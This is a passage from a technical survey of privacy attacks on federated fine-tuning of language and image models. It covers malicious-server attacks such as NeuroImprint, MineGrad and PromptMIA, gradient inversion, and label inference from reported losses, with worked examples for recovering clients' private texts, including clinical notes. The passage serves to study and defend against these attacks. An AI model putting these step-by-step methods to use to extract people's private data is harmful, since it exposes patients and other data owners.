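As of December 2026, there appears to be no published attack that recovers text from the gradients of a soft prompt. The claim that gradient matching could work on prompts is therefore an inference from the chain rule and from results on other kinds of updates. But the lack of a published attack isn't strong evidence of safety. Kalikman and colleagues warn that the failure of existing attacks in realistic settings can make the risk look smaller than it is.

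The closest demonstration involves images. *MIP* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2024) attacks CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. One network processes the clients' private images, and another processes the soft prompt and the class names. The model multiplies the two outputs to get a score for each class.

The server first applies the client's gradient to the prompt and measures how the text network's output changes. It uses this change to estimate the gradient at that output, which also identifies the image's class. It then adjusts a random image until the image produces a gradient close to the estimate. Without this estimate, fewer than 1% of attacks on soft prompts succeeded.

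Zhou and colleagues used it to recover recognisable handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, although the typical pixel error was about 17% of the full brightness range. For small colour photographs, the error was about 35%. These averages exclude attempts that ended in random noise. Each attack targeted a single image. Recovery became almost impossible with image networks built from the more complex blocks that CLIP uses.

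*MIP* shows that prompt gradients can reveal private inputs, but the attack depends on CLIP's structure. CLIP multiplies the image's output by the text's output, so the gradient at the text output is a multiple of the image's features. A language model has no equivalent point because the prompt and the private text mix in every layer. But even a poor reconstruction can reveal what an image shows. In one test in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Prompt Tuning under Data Heterogeneity* (2026), CLIP put 75% of the reconstructions in the same class as the originals despite large pixel errors.

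For text, there is direct evidence of a weaker leak, which reveals whether an example was used in training. *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* (2025) reports this attack, called membership inference, on soft prompts trained for RoBERTa-base. For film reviews, the attack had an AUC of 0.561, meaning it ranked a training example above an unused one 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A FedPrompt server receives a trained prompt from each client in every round, so it could attempt the same attack on individual clients.

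## What can a server recover if it alters the model it sends?

Clients in federated training run whatever model the server sends them. The server usually supplies the pretrained model before training starts and new values for the adapter or prompt in every round. A client can't easily tell whether these values came from honest averaging, so a malicious server can choose values that make the client's update reveal more than it normally would. Researchers have used this approach to recover more than half of a client's training texts from one round of adapter updates, even under secure aggregation.

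### Keeping the examples apart

An honest-but-curious server can recover a linear layer's input by dividing the layer's weight gradient by its bias gradient, but if the layer processed several inputs, the result is a mixture of them. A malicious server can prevent the mixing by setting the parameters so that each input changes a different part of the model. It then recovers each input from the part that input changed.

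*Robbing the Fed*, a 2021 paper by Liam Fowl and colleagues, showed that a server can recover images by adding a layer of ReLU neurons to the model. Every neuron computes the same score for an input, a weighted sum of its values, but each has a different threshold and activates only when the score is above it. An input that scores between two neighbouring thresholds activates the neuron with the lower threshold but not the one with the higher. Subtracting one neuron's gradient from the other's cancels the contributions of inputs that activated both and leaves only those of inputs that scored between the two thresholds.

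For example, the two inputs might be (2, −1, 3) and (0, 4, 1), with error signals of 0.5 and 0.25. If each input's score is the sum of its first and third entries, the scores are 5 and 1.

| Neuron | Responds to | Weight gradient | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0 | both inputs | (1, 0.5, 1.75) | 0.75 |
| Threshold 3 | the first input | (1, −0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 |
| Difference | | (0, 1, 0.25) | 0.25 |

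Dividing the last row's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives (0, 4, 1), and dividing the middle row's gives (2, −1, 3). The server has recovered both inputs exactly. (The subtraction works because each input has the same error signal at both neurons.)

To space the thresholds well, the server needs a rough estimate of how the clients' inputs will score, which it gets from similar public data. Some inputs will still fall between the same two thresholds and mix. If 800 texts fall at random into 2,000 equally likely intervals, about 67% of them will have an interval to themselves.

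*Decepticons* (2022), also by Fowl and colleagues, applied corrupted parameters to language models. It added a tag that marks all the pieces of one example, so the server can reassemble them.

Adapters seemed to leave less room for such attacks because they have so few neurons. In *Gradient Inversion Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Sami, Sen and colleagues showed in 2025 that a server can overcome this limit with image models. Their adapters had 64 neurons each, compared with 3,072 in the layer used in an earlier attack on full fine-tuning. The researchers spread the thresholds over adapters in many layers and altered the frozen model so that it passed the image patches along almost unchanged. They recovered 110 of the 128 patches from an update on 32 small images. With only eight neurons per adapter, one round revealed only one patch of an example image, but they recovered the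 whole image by targeting different patches in each of five rounds.

### NeuroImprint: one neuron for each text

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Efficiency to Leakage*, extended this approach to text and to the Adam optimizer. Adam defeats the subtraction in *Robbing the Fed* because it doesn't apply gradients directly. It changes each parameter by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\, \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}$$

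where $\hat m$ is a running average of the parameter's past gradients, $\hat v$ is a running average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. A neuron with a low threshold responds to many texts over many steps, and its final change depends on the sizes and order of all their gradients. Different sequences of gradients can produce the same change, so the server can't work backwards to the gradients it needs to subtract.

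The problem goes away if only one text ever activates the neuron. When the neuron first receives a gradient $g$, the averages are $\hat m = g$ and $\hat v = g^2$ if this is the first training step, so the formula reduces to $-\eta$ times the sign of $g$. (At a later step, or after it, the averages change the size of the move, but they change it by the same factor for all the neuron's parameters.)

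Suppose the neuron's weight gradient is (1, −0.5, 1.5) and its bias gradient is 0.5. With plain gradient steps, the server divides the weight changes by the bias change and gets (2, −1, 3). With Adam, every parameter moves up or down by the same amount, so the division gives (1, −1, 1). The server recovers only the signs of the input, but these are often enough to identify a token. For BERT, the attack compresses each embedding to 64 numbers, and 64 signs allow far more combinations than there are tokens in the vocabulary.

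NeuroImprint, Shi and colleagues' attack, uses a parallel adapter at the embedding layer, meaning one that processes the embeddings alongside the main model. They made two changes so that each text activates one neuron:

- They replaced ReLU with a function that responds only within a narrow range of scores. A text then activates the one neuron whose range contains its score, instead of every neuron with a lower threshold.
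- The adapter joins the vectors of all the tokens in a text into one long vector. A single neuron can therefore store the whole text with its words in order.

In the main experiments, each of ten clients held 800 texts and went through them once, in 16 batches of 50. The adapter had 2,000 neurons. The table shows the results for questions about clinical records. The similarity score compares the meaning of the original and recovered texts, with 1 being a perfect match.

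| Model | Plain steps: texts recovered | Similarity | AdamW: texts recovered | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.6% | 0.96 | 75.1% | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 | 68.8% | 0.96 | 73.9% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion weights | 77.6% | 0.96 | 73.6% | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 75.0% | 0.97 | 72.3% | 0.85 |

The abstract gives a recovery rate of 59 to 79% across all four datasets, although one of the 30 results was 53%. These rates are close to what one would expect from chance collisions with 800 texts and 2,000 neurons. They rose when the researchers added neurons or gave the client fewer texts.

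When clients use AdamW, the recovery rate alone overstates what the server can read. With GPT-2, NeuroImprint "recovered" 65% of a set of school mathematics problems, but the recovered texts had an average similarity to the originals of only 0.52. In a clinical example, the attack replaced "and" with "argues" and "was" with "seemed", but the text still named the patient's heart disease, diabetes and several drugs, which are the details that matter most for privacy.

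Shi and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the recovered text. The result was fluent, but it changed the patient's time of death from the afternoon to the morning and moved the date by several months. An attacker who cleans up a text this way may end up with convincing errors. (The paper's mathematics example under AdamW is also hard to interpret. It is a smooth paraphrase in a different word order, which looking up one token at a time shouldn't produce.)

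The public data doesn't have to match the client's data closely. When the server set its thresholds using general questions about Wikipedia articles, it recovered 58% of the clinical texts with plain steps and 65% with AdamW. Public medical questions gave slightly lower rates, 53% and 57%, although Shi and colleagues conclude that specialised data transfers better. The attack did worst when the server used the Wikipedia questions to recover private medical questions, at 25% and 47%.

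### What NeuroImprint does to the model

The adapter is supposed to leave the model's predictions unchanged. It adds the same number to every entry of a text's embeddings, and layer normalisation cancels that number by subtracting the average of the entries. Shi and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 on news topics. Depending on how they divided the data among clients, accuracy with the altered adapter ranged from 1.1 points lower to 0.7 points higher than without it.

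However, their proof of this cancellation implies that the adapter's output has no effect on the loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to that output would then be zero, so the neurons would receive no gradient and store nothing. Since the attack worked in the experiments, either the cancellation was incomplete or the implementation differs from the description. The proof also doesn't cover Qwen2 and Llama 3.2, which use a kind of normalisation that doesn't subtract the average.

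Secure aggregation doesn't stop NeuroImprint. The server sends the working adapter only to the client it wants to attack. The other clients get a version whose neurons almost never activate, so they add almost nothing to the adapter's part of the summed updates, and the server can read the victim's update from the sum. Recovery remained stable with 5 to 25 clients.

The server has to send each client a different adapter for this. If all ten clients had received the same one, their 8,000 texts would have shared 2,000 neurons, and fewer than 2% of the texts would have had a neuron to themselves. The server also couldn't have told which client each recovered text came from.

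The biggest practical restriction is the kind of adapter the attack needs. The layer that stores the texts can't be a LoRA adapter, because the low rank would destroy too much information. The rest of the model can use LoRA, which hardly affected the results, including on models with 7 and 8 billion weights. The server must supply the adapter's structure as well as its values, because the attack needs a special activation function and a step that joins the tokens. A hospital whose software builds only standard LoRA adapters wouldn't run this adapter.

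### MineGrad: making one token dominate

*MineGrad* attacks LoRA itself. The gradient of LoRA's matrix $A$ contains too few mixtures for an honest-but-curious server to separate the tokens of a longer text. A malicious server can avoid having to separate them by making each mixture very uneven.

Suppose a mixture contains "appointment", with embedding (2, −1, 3) and coefficient 100, and "missed", with embedding (0, 4, 1) and coefficient 1. The sum is (200, −96, 301). Dividing by 100 gives (2, −0.96, 3.01), which is almost exactly the embedding of "appointment".

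To produce such mixtures, the server alters both the frozen model and the LoRA matrices:

1. It gives every position in the text a strong numerical marker, which replaces the model's normal position information.
2. It sets most layers to pass their input along nearly unchanged, so the tokens reach each LoRA module intact.
3. It sets the LoRA matrices so that each row of the gradient of $A$ gives a much larger coefficient to one chosen position than to the others.
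4. It reads one token from each row, and assigns different positions to different layers.

The server also reverses the usual starting values, so that $A$ is zero and $B$ isn't. The product $BA$ is still zero, but the first gradient of $A$ now contains the inputs. (The paper applies the matrices in the opposite order, so its $B$ corresponds to $A$ here.)

At rank 4, four layers are enough to target 16 tokens. In tests on 100 texts of this length from each of five datasets, *MineGrad* recovered RoBERTa and BERT-base inputs perfectly or almost perfectly. BERT-large was slightly harder, with ROUGE-L scores of 0.91 to 0.94 out of 1. The attack also recovered more than 99% of tokens from GPT-2. A low rank offered little protection, since the attack worked as well at rank 2 with several layers as at rank 16 with one.

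Longer texts are harder to recover. In texts of 32 tokens, the same four layers yielded only about 80% of the 16 targeted tokens. With eight layers, the researchers reconstructed examples with all 32 tokens. RoBERTa-base has 12 layers, and the attack uses the last one for another purpose. One LoRA matrix of rank 4 in each of the other 11 would reveal at most 44 tokens, a small part of a 300-token clinical note.

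Batching texts also weakens the attack. For a batch of eight texts, *MineGrad* recovered at least 97.8% of the tokens, but for 64 texts it recovered only 42 to 52%. The method finds which words occur at each position across the batch, but doesn't link words from the same text. With eight clinical notes, the server might learn that one note has "malignant" as its fifth word and another has "benign", without knowing which patient has which diagnosis.

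*MineGrad* needs no public data, but it needs more control than NeuroImprint because it rewrites the frozen model. It also isn't designed to keep the model useful. Most layers do almost nothing, and the final layer gives nearly all the probability to one class regardless of the text. The paper defends this by arguing that the server will have the data before a user notices poor results, since the attack takes a single round and phones often train in the background at night.

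As with NeuroImprint, the server can get around secure aggregation by treating clients differently. It sends the altered LoRA matrices to the victim and matrices of zeros to everyone else, which makes the other clients' gradients zero. With 100 clients, the attack still recovered every token from texts of 16 tokens. Random noise had little effect up to a standard deviation of 1, but clipping the gradients, which limits their size, made the attack fail.

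### PromptMIA: testing for a known record

In some versions of federated prompt tuning, clients share a pool of soft prompts instead of a single one. Each prompt has a vector called a *key*. For every input, the client computes another vector, the *query*, and selects the prompts whose keys are most similar to it. The client trains only those prompts, so its update shows which ones it selected.

*Leveraging Soft Prompts for Privacy Attacks in Federated Prompt Tuning* (Nguyen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses these choices for membership inference. Its attack, PromptMIA, determines whether the client trained on a record that the server already has, such as a photograph. It doesn't recover any text or images.

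In the standard setting, the pool has 20 prompts and the client selects four for each input. The server replaces four of the keys with new ones that are slightly more similar to the record's query than any ordinary key. A client that has the record will select these four prompts for it, so the server then checks whether all four have changed.

Without added noise, this test can't miss a record that the client trained on, so the only errors are false alarms. A simpler version, in which all four planted keys are identical to the record's query, produces many false alarms because any input that selects one key tends to select the other three. PromptMIA reduces this problem by pointing the keys in different directions, which also makes them harder to detect. False alarms still become more common in large batches, because several inputs can each select some of the planted keys.

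The researchers tested PromptMIA mainly on three image models, ViT, DeiT and ConViT, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and a mixture of four other image collections. The attack was right more than 90% of the time in the main tests, compared with 50% for guessing. With batches of 1,024 images, accuracy fell to about 80% on the mixed collection. The attack worked much better after a few rounds of training than on a new pool, because trained keys move close to the clients' ordinary data, which then matches them instead of the planted keys.

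The evidence for text is limited to a small test with ViLT, a model that handles both images and text. Nguyen and colleagues tested the attack on pictures of food with captions, then on the text alone, and report high success rates in both cases. They didn't test a large language model. The attack also doesn't apply to FedPrompt, because each client trains the same prompt on all its texts and the server has no selection to observe.

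PromptMIA needs no public data and doesn't alter the frozen model, but the server has to know how the client computes queries to place the keys. Nguyen and colleagues measured how often the attack succeeds, but not how the planted keys affect the model's accuracy.

They argue that secure aggregation is hard to use here because the best methods for combining prompt pools match similar prompts before merging them, while existing protocols only add up updates. They didn't test this. If the server used plain averaging, secure aggregation would hide which client had selected the planted prompts. The sum could still show that all four planted prompts had changed, but with many clients this would often happen by chance.

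Nguyen and colleagues also claim that adding noise to gradients for differential privacy doesn't help, because the attack depends on which prompts change, not how they change. This is true only if the client adds noise to the selected prompts alone. A correct implementation adds noise to the whole update, so every prompt changes.

### Could clients notice?

Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, argue that attacks by malicious servers can't be both highly effective and hard to detect, especially when clients use common normalisation techniques and federated averaging. They conclude that basic monitoring can often catch such attacks. The three recent attacks all leave signs that a client could look for:

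| Attack | Possible signs |
|---|---|
| NeuroImprint | identical rows in the weight matrices, unusual biases, a special activation function, a very large adapter |
| *MineGrad* | a frozen model that differs from the public version and predicts the same class for every text |
| PromptMIA | four keys that have changed abruptly |

*MineGrad* would be the easiest to detect. BERT and RoBERTa are public, so a hospital could compare the server's copy with the original. If the server supplied a private model, the hospital could still find the problem by running the model on a few test sentences.

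A test of accuracy might not reveal NeuroImprint, but a close inspection would. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the repeated rows could expose it, and say that disguising them would make the attack less effective. The adapter's size is another clue. An adapter that can store 2,000 texts takes up about 200 megabytes for Llama 3.2, while a rank-8 LoRA adapter for RoBERTa-large takes up about 3 megabytes.

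Planted keys are harder to identify. Nguyen and colleagues tried standard outlier-detection methods. Only one caught every planted key, and 73% of its warnings were false. These methods examined one pool at a time. Comparing the pool with an earlier version might work better, but each client in the experiments took part in only one round in eight on average, and ordinary keys also change between rounds.

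A server may also be able to alter the model in ways that pass the known checks. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2023) finds that one class of attacks always requires handmade changes that clients can detect in the weights, while another leaves visible evidence in the gradients. But it also describes an attack that avoids both signs, in which the server trains the altered model together with a secret decoder and separates the examples in a form that only the decoder can reveal.

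All of this assumes that somebody checks the model before training on it. A hospital with security staff could do so, and several hospitals could compare their copies to see whether the server had sent them different versions. The owner of a phone that trains overnight probably won't check the model.

### Would a real operator do this?

A company or hospital that runs a server has good reasons not to attack its clients. In cross-silo training, if a participating organisation found altered weights, the operator could lose the project and face legal action. An operator that also writes the clients' software wouldn't need these attacks, since it could make the software upload the texts directly.

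The attacks are therefore most relevant when clients control their own software but accept a model or adapter from someone else. *TriShield* (2026), which proposes a defence, assumes this arrangement, with a malicious server that chooses the initial model and adapter but does not control the clients' training code. *MineGrad* fits this arrangement because it only changes parameter values, whereas NeuroImprint also needs the clients to accept an unusual adapter.

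Even a well-meaning operator's server could send an altered model. A single employee or an intruder could alter it without the organisation's knowledge, or a government could order the operator to do so. Brief access would be enough for an attack that needs only one round.

There is little evidence about whether, or how often, these attacks happen in practice. The results come from simulations, and Shi and colleagues state that they didn't test any deployed system. Other participants can pose a risk even when the server is completely trustworthy. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026), a single malicious client recovered other clients' exact training sentences from the combined gradients.

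## What can leak from FedBPT, which sends no gradients?

In each round, a FedBPT client sends the server the prompt vector where its search ended (500 numbers), eight step lengths and one loss. The server can't run gradient inversion directly on these numbers, but they still depend on the client's private texts and labels. Sun and colleagues describe FedBPT as privacy-preserving but don't test this, and as of December 2026 there appears to be no published attack on it. Conclusions about what its messages leak are therefore inferences from the protocol, although researchers have measured leaks from other kinds of trained prompts.

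### Why gradient inversion doesn't carry over

For FedBPT, an attacker's nearest equivalent of gradient matching would be to guess the client's texts, run the client's whole search on them, and compare the result with the one the client sent.

This comparison is unreliable because the client draws its candidates and altered texts at random and doesn't share them. Two searches on the same texts end in different places, so a mismatch doesn't show that a guess is wrong. The attacker also has no gradient to follow towards a better guess, because the texts affect the end point only through the ranking of the candidates, and a small change to a guess usually leaves that ranking unchanged.

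*DAGER*'s token test also fails, because it relies on a weight gradient being a mixture of the client's token embeddings, and FedBPT's end point is instead a sum of random draws.

### How many bits can one round carry?

The 500 numbers are enough to hold a client's eight film reviews. At four bytes each, the numbers take up 16,000 bits. The reviews, at 25 tokens each and 16 bits per token, take up 8 × 25 × 16 = 3,200 bits, a fifth as much.

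Most of the content of the 500 numbers comes from the client's random draws, which don't depend on its data. The data only determines which candidates the client keeps. With the default population of five, a client that keeps two has ten possible pairs to choose from, so each iteration can reveal at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits about the data, and eight iterations at most 27 bits. The step lengths follow from the same draws and choices, so they don't raise this limit. The loss, a four-byte number, adds at most 32 bits, for a total of at most 59 bits per round.

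One round therefore can't carry eight arbitrary reviews. But a client uses the same reviews in every round, and after 55 rounds the combined limit exceeds 3,200 bits. Ordinary sentences are also predictable. If a language model could reduce the uncertainty about each token to five bits, the reviews would contain only 1,000 bits, and 17 rounds would be enough in principle.

These are upper limits, and the server would learn much less in practice. It doesn't know the five candidates, for example, so it can't tell which pair the client kept. But even a small leak can matter, since a single bit can distinguish "benign" from "malignant".

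### The direction of the search

The server knows where each client's search started and ended. Clients keep the candidates with the best scores, so on average the search moves toward lower loss.

The signal is weak. If the score has a constant slope across the cloud, the best two of five candidates lie an average of 0.83 step lengths downhill, which adds up to 6.6 over eight iterations. Over the same iterations, the search drifts about 45 step lengths in the other 499 directions by chance. The cosine of the angle between the client's total move and the downhill direction is therefore about 0.15. A completely random move would typically have a cosine of about 0.04, positive or negative.

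A server could combine many rounds to estimate the slope better, because the downhill parts add up while the random parts partly cancel. If the slope never changed, 50 rounds would raise the cosine to about 0.72. But the slope changes as the prompt improves, so the cosine would be lower than that.

Even a perfect estimate would give the server only the slope with respect to $z$, which compresses the soft prompt's gradient from 51,200 numbers to 500. FedPrompt clients reveal more than this, and apparently no published attack recovers text from their prompt gradients. FedBPT's slope is also the slope of a ratio of two losses, one of which is computed on altered texts that the server never receives. The search direction is therefore probably a smaller risk than the reported loss.

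### What the loss gives away

A client computes the reported loss on its real texts, with the prompt it sends and without random changes. RoBERTa is public, so a server operator can run the same prompt on guessed texts and check whether the loss matches the reported one.

Suppose a clinic has two notes, and the server has a list of four notes that includes them. The losses are made up.

| Note | Loss with round 1's prompt | Loss with round 2's prompt |
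|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Average reported by the clinic | 0.375 | 0.30 |

In round 1, the clinic's two losses must add up to 0.75, which fits either notes A and D or notes B and C. In round 2, they must add up to 0.60, which fits only A and D, so the server now knows that the clinic used those two notes.

This would be a form of membership inference, because the server could identify only notes already on its list. Longer lists and larger clients would require more rounds and a much bigger search. Small numerical differences between the clinic's model and the server's copy would also make the comparison less precise.

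A loss can reveal labels even more efficiently. Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores*, show that a single exact loss is enough to recover every label if the attacker can choose the model's predictions. For five examples, the attacker predicts label 1 with probabilities of 2/3, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and 11/12. The odds are then 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 to one, all prime numbers. If the true labels are 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1, the average loss is about 0.747. The attacker computes

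$$(3 \times 4 \times 6 \times 8 \times 12)\, e^{-5 \times 0.747} \approx 165 = 3 \times 5 \times 11$$

No other set of these primes has the product 165, so the second, third and fifth labels must be 1. Aggarwal and colleagues were partly concerned with machine-learning competitions, where an entrant could use this method to learn the hidden test labels from a score.

The method needs very precise losses when there are many labels, although an attacker can recover the labels over several queries. For eight labels, an ordinary four-byte loss is precise enough. A follow-up paper, *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021), proves that suitable predictions exist for any level of noise, but finding them is computationally hard in general.

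A FedBPT server can't choose a separate prediction for each text, because one prompt applies to all of them. But if it knows a client's eight texts, it can compute the model's prediction for each one and try all 256 combinations of labels. The server might know the texts if they are public posts and only the labels, such as private judgements about the posts, are secret. If it doesn't know the texts, it can't match labels to them.

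FedBPT may still leak how many of a client's examples belong to each class. Suppose a prompt makes the model answer "yes" with probability 0.9 to every note. The loss is then 0.11 for a note labelled "yes" and 2.30 for a note labelled "no". If a hospital with eight notes reports an average loss of 0.38, seven of its notes are labelled "yes".

Overfitted prompts, like the one that put all 16 test articles in class one, come close to this case. The server could identify such a prompt by running it on public texts. Unbalanced clients were probably common in FedBPT's non-IID tests. If Sun and colleagues divided each class separately among the clients, as many studies do, about three in ten clients would have had film reviews of only one class. However, the client that learned to give only one answer had trained alone with plain Black-Box Tuning. A FedBPT client's prompt moves for only eight iterations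 from the shared starting point, and the ratio discourages such shortcuts, so the prompt should show the client's class balance less clearly.

### A server that chooses the prompt

A malicious FedBPT server can choose the prompt on which a client measures its loss. It sends that prompt as the starting mean, with a step length close to zero. The client's candidates are then nearly identical, so its search ends almost where it began, and the loss it reports is close to the loss on the server's prompt. Unless the clients generate the matrix $A$ themselves, the server also chooses $A$ before training, and can pick one that can produce whichever prompts it wants.

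For example, the server could use two prompts to count how many of a hospital's notes mention HIV. It would train them in advance on public notes to produce these probabilities of "yes":

| Note | First prompt | Second prompt | Sum of the two losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions HIV | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.41 |
| Doesn't mention HIV | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.39 |

The sums are the same whether the hospital labelled a note "yes" or "no", so the labels cancel out. If the two average losses add up to 1.64, a quarter of the notes mention HIV, which is two notes for a hospital with eight.

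Nobody appears to have tested this attack. Real prompts would produce less consistent probabilities, so the count would be an estimate. A careful client could also notice the tiny step length. But the attack takes only two rounds, and the altered values have the same format as unaltered ones.

### What researchers have learned from trained prompts

*Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* reports the closest measurement to FedBPT, an AUC of 0.561 for membership inference on RoBERTa-base soft prompts with film reviews. In the attack, LiRA, the attacker trains eight "shadow" prompts to learn how the model behaves on examples that were or weren't in the training data. Training the prompt with differential privacy at ε = 8 reduced the AUC to 0.526.

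These are averages over many examples, and an attacker may be more certain about a few of them. On a collection of news texts, LiRA identified 1.9% of the training examples while wrongly flagging 1% of the unused ones, about twice what chance would identify at that false-positive rate.

Prompts for image models have leaked much more. In *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Prompts in Visual Prompt Learning*, Wu, Wen and colleagues (2023) studied prompts that consist of a trainable border of pixels around each image. They used these prompts to infer facts about the training set as a whole, such as the share of men in a set of portraits, which is called *property inference*. The attacker trains 2,000 prompts on datasets with known properties, then trains a classifier to predict the property from the prompt alone.

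| Property | Possible answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training images, all four datasets | 500 or 2,000 | 100% |
| Number of training images, CIFAR-10 | six values from 500 to 2,000 | 95.4% |
| Share of men, celebrity portraits | 30% or 70% | 93.0–99.8% |
| Share of men, celebrity portraits | 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% | 90.3% |

With 400 attack prompts instead of 2,000, the results were almost as good. The attacker did need the same pretrained model and similar data.

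Wu and colleagues also inferred membership with up to 93% accuracy. The attack worked better on prompts that had overfitted, which happened with longer training and smaller datasets. Adding a little random noise to the prompts hid membership with an acceptable loss of usefulness, but hiding properties took so much noise that the prompts became useless. An attacker who trained the classifier on noisy prompts could still infer the size of the dataset at the highest noise level tested.

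Bian, Zhang and colleagues, in *Your Prompts Are Not Safe*, infer membership without seeing any of the prompted model's outputs. Their attack on image-and-text models such as CLIP compares the features of a prompt with those of an image, because a trained prompt's features tend to be closer to those of its training images. Its average AUC over nine datasets was 0.876, compared with 0.771 for attacks that use outputs. The attack relies on the model placing prompts and images in the same space, so it wouldn't transfer directly to RoBERTa or Llama 2.

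*Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Prompt Tuning under Data Heterogeneity* reports a much weaker result for federated training with CLIP. The attacker used statistics of each uploaded prompt, such as its length and its change between rounds, and the final AUC was between 0.449 and 0.502. But clients had added noise for differential privacy, so this result is weak evidence about uploads without noise, such as FedBPT's.

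All these prompts came from gradient-based training, usually with more data than a FedBPT client has. FedBPT's random search should obscure individual examples, but its tiny training sets make overfitting more likely, and it is unknown which effect is stronger. Property inference would be a natural first test, because a property such as class balance takes only a few bits to express. A server could simulate FedBPT clients on public reviews with different class balances and train a classifier to predict the balance from their uploads.

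### Is random search private by itself?

Differential privacy usually works by adding random noise. A search without gradients is already random, which raises the question of whether it needs any extra noise.

The random directions used by common zeroth-order methods do not by themselves make the updates differentially private. Gupta, Razaviyayn and Sharan (2025) prove this with a counterexample in *On the Inherent Privacy of Zeroth Order Projected Gradient Descent*. If the loss on a dataset is zero for every setting of the parameters, the two-point estimate compares two zero losses and returns exactly zero in any random direction. If one record changes and the loss is no longer zero everywhere, the estimate is almost never exactly zero. Anyone who sees the update can then tell the two datasets apart, which differential privacy does not allow for any finite ε.

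Gupta and colleagues also show that hiding the intermediate steps and starting from a random point doesn't solve the problem in general. For some loss functions, the privacy loss grows faster than the number of steps. These are worst-case results, and Gupta and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which a zeroth-order method without added noise resisted membership inference about as well as ordinary training with noise at ε = 10.

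*Differentially Private Distributed Optimization via the Intrinsic Randomness of Zeroth-Order Estimators* (Wang and Tang, 2026) derives privacy guarantees from the randomness of one two-point estimator, which draws its directions uniformly from a ball. These guarantees needn't conflict with the earlier counterexamples, since they cover one method under stated conditions and the counterexamples may fall outside those conditions.

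Neither result covers CMA-ES. The zero-loss counterexample doesn't work there, because CMA-ES moves to new random candidates even when all the losses are equal. But FedBPT's reported loss causes a similar problem, because it is fully determined by the uploaded prompt and the client's data. Changing one note would almost always change the loss, so a server that knew all the other notes could tell the two versions of the data apart. FedBPT as published is therefore not differentially private, however random its search is.

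### FedES and the shared seed

Sending only losses might seem safer than sending a prompt vector. Lan (2023), in *Communication Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Based on Evolution Strategies*, proposes such a method, FedES, for training a whole network. The server first gives all clients a common random seed. A round then goes like this:

1. The server sends the current weights $w$.
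2. For each batch $b$ of its data, client $k$ uses the seed to generate a random change $\epsilon_k^b$ to the weights. It computes half the difference between the losses at $w + \epsilon_k^b$ and $w - \epsilon_k^b$.
3. It sends these numbers, written $l_k^b$, to the server.
4. The server generates the same random changes and estimates the client's gradient:

$$\tilde g_k = \frac{1}{\sigma^2 B_k}\sum_{b=1}^{B_k} l_k^b\, \epsilon_k^b$$

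Here $B_k$ is the number of batches and $\sigma$ is the size of the random changes. In a test on MNIST, clients uploaded about 20,000 times fewer numbers than with ordinary gradient descent, and the network reached 95.6% accuracy.

Lan claims that an outsider without the seed learns nothing from the messages. This is slightly too strong, because the number of values in a message shows how many batches the client has, and therefore roughly how much data. More importantly, the claim doesn't apply to the server, which holds the seed and computes $\tilde g_k$ as part of the method. The other clients also hold the seed, so any of them that intercepted a message could also compute it. Encrypting the connection would keep outsiders from reading the messages in any federated method.

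Step 4 gives a very noisy estimate of the full gradient, since it uses 94 directions in a space of 1.9 million dimensions. But each $l_k^b$ is an exact measurement along a direction the server knows, so the server can test a guessed batch against it.

FedBPT clients are better protected in this respect because they keep their random draws secret. An implementation could easily lose this protection, for example by generating the draws from a seed the server knows so that experiments are repeatable. The server could then reconstruct the five candidates in the first iteration, compute the step length each of the ten possible pairs would produce, and compare these lengths with the one the client reported. Repeating this for each iteration would reveal most or all of the client's choices. Generating the matrix $A$ from a shared seed doesn't cause this problem, because $A$ isn't secret.

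### What other clients can learn

With ten clients, the new shared mean is the average of five end points, which hides the individual ones. But if there are three hospitals and the server keeps only the best result, that hospital's end point becomes the new mean, and the other two receive it exactly.

The covariance matrix that the server sends out also leaks information about the selected clients. A client that knows the update rule can subtract the old matrix, suitably scaled, from the new one. With five selected clients, the remainder combines their five steps with the server's path, so all five steps must lie in a space of at most six dimensions. This reveals more than the average does, though it doesn't identify each client's step.

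FedAvg clients receive a complete model trained on everyone's text, which could reveal much more than what FedBPT clients receive. Language models memorise some of their training text, so a curious client can try to extract other clients' text from the shared model. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, tested this on emails with four clients and 60 rounds of training. Given the first 80% of an email, an 8-billion-weight Llama model completed 0.4% of the emails almost word for word in the first ten rounds, and 1.6% in rounds 41 to 50. Larger models generally leaked more. The attacker could improve the results by comparing consecutive versions of the model and favouring words that had become more probable.

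The risk is greater for unusual strings such as phone and credit card numbers. *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering* (Rashid, Dasu and colleagues, 2023) found that models from intermediate rounds can leak more than the final one. A malicious client recovered up to 63% of the sensitive strings without interfering in training, and up to 71% by tampering with the weights most responsible for memorising such strings. Neither attack needed gradients or help from the server.

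These attacks don't apply to FedBPT, because it never changes the model's weights. The model may have memorised text from its original training, but not the clients' notes. Only the shared prompt and search settings depend on the notes, and each client can add at most 59 bits to them per round, so they can hold far less memorised text than millions of weights could.

### What the model provider sees

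If FedBPT runs on a remote model, the model provider receives the clients' texts directly and needs no attack to recover them. A client can withhold the labels by computing the loss itself from the scores the model returns, but the provider can often guess the label of a film review or clinical note by reading it.

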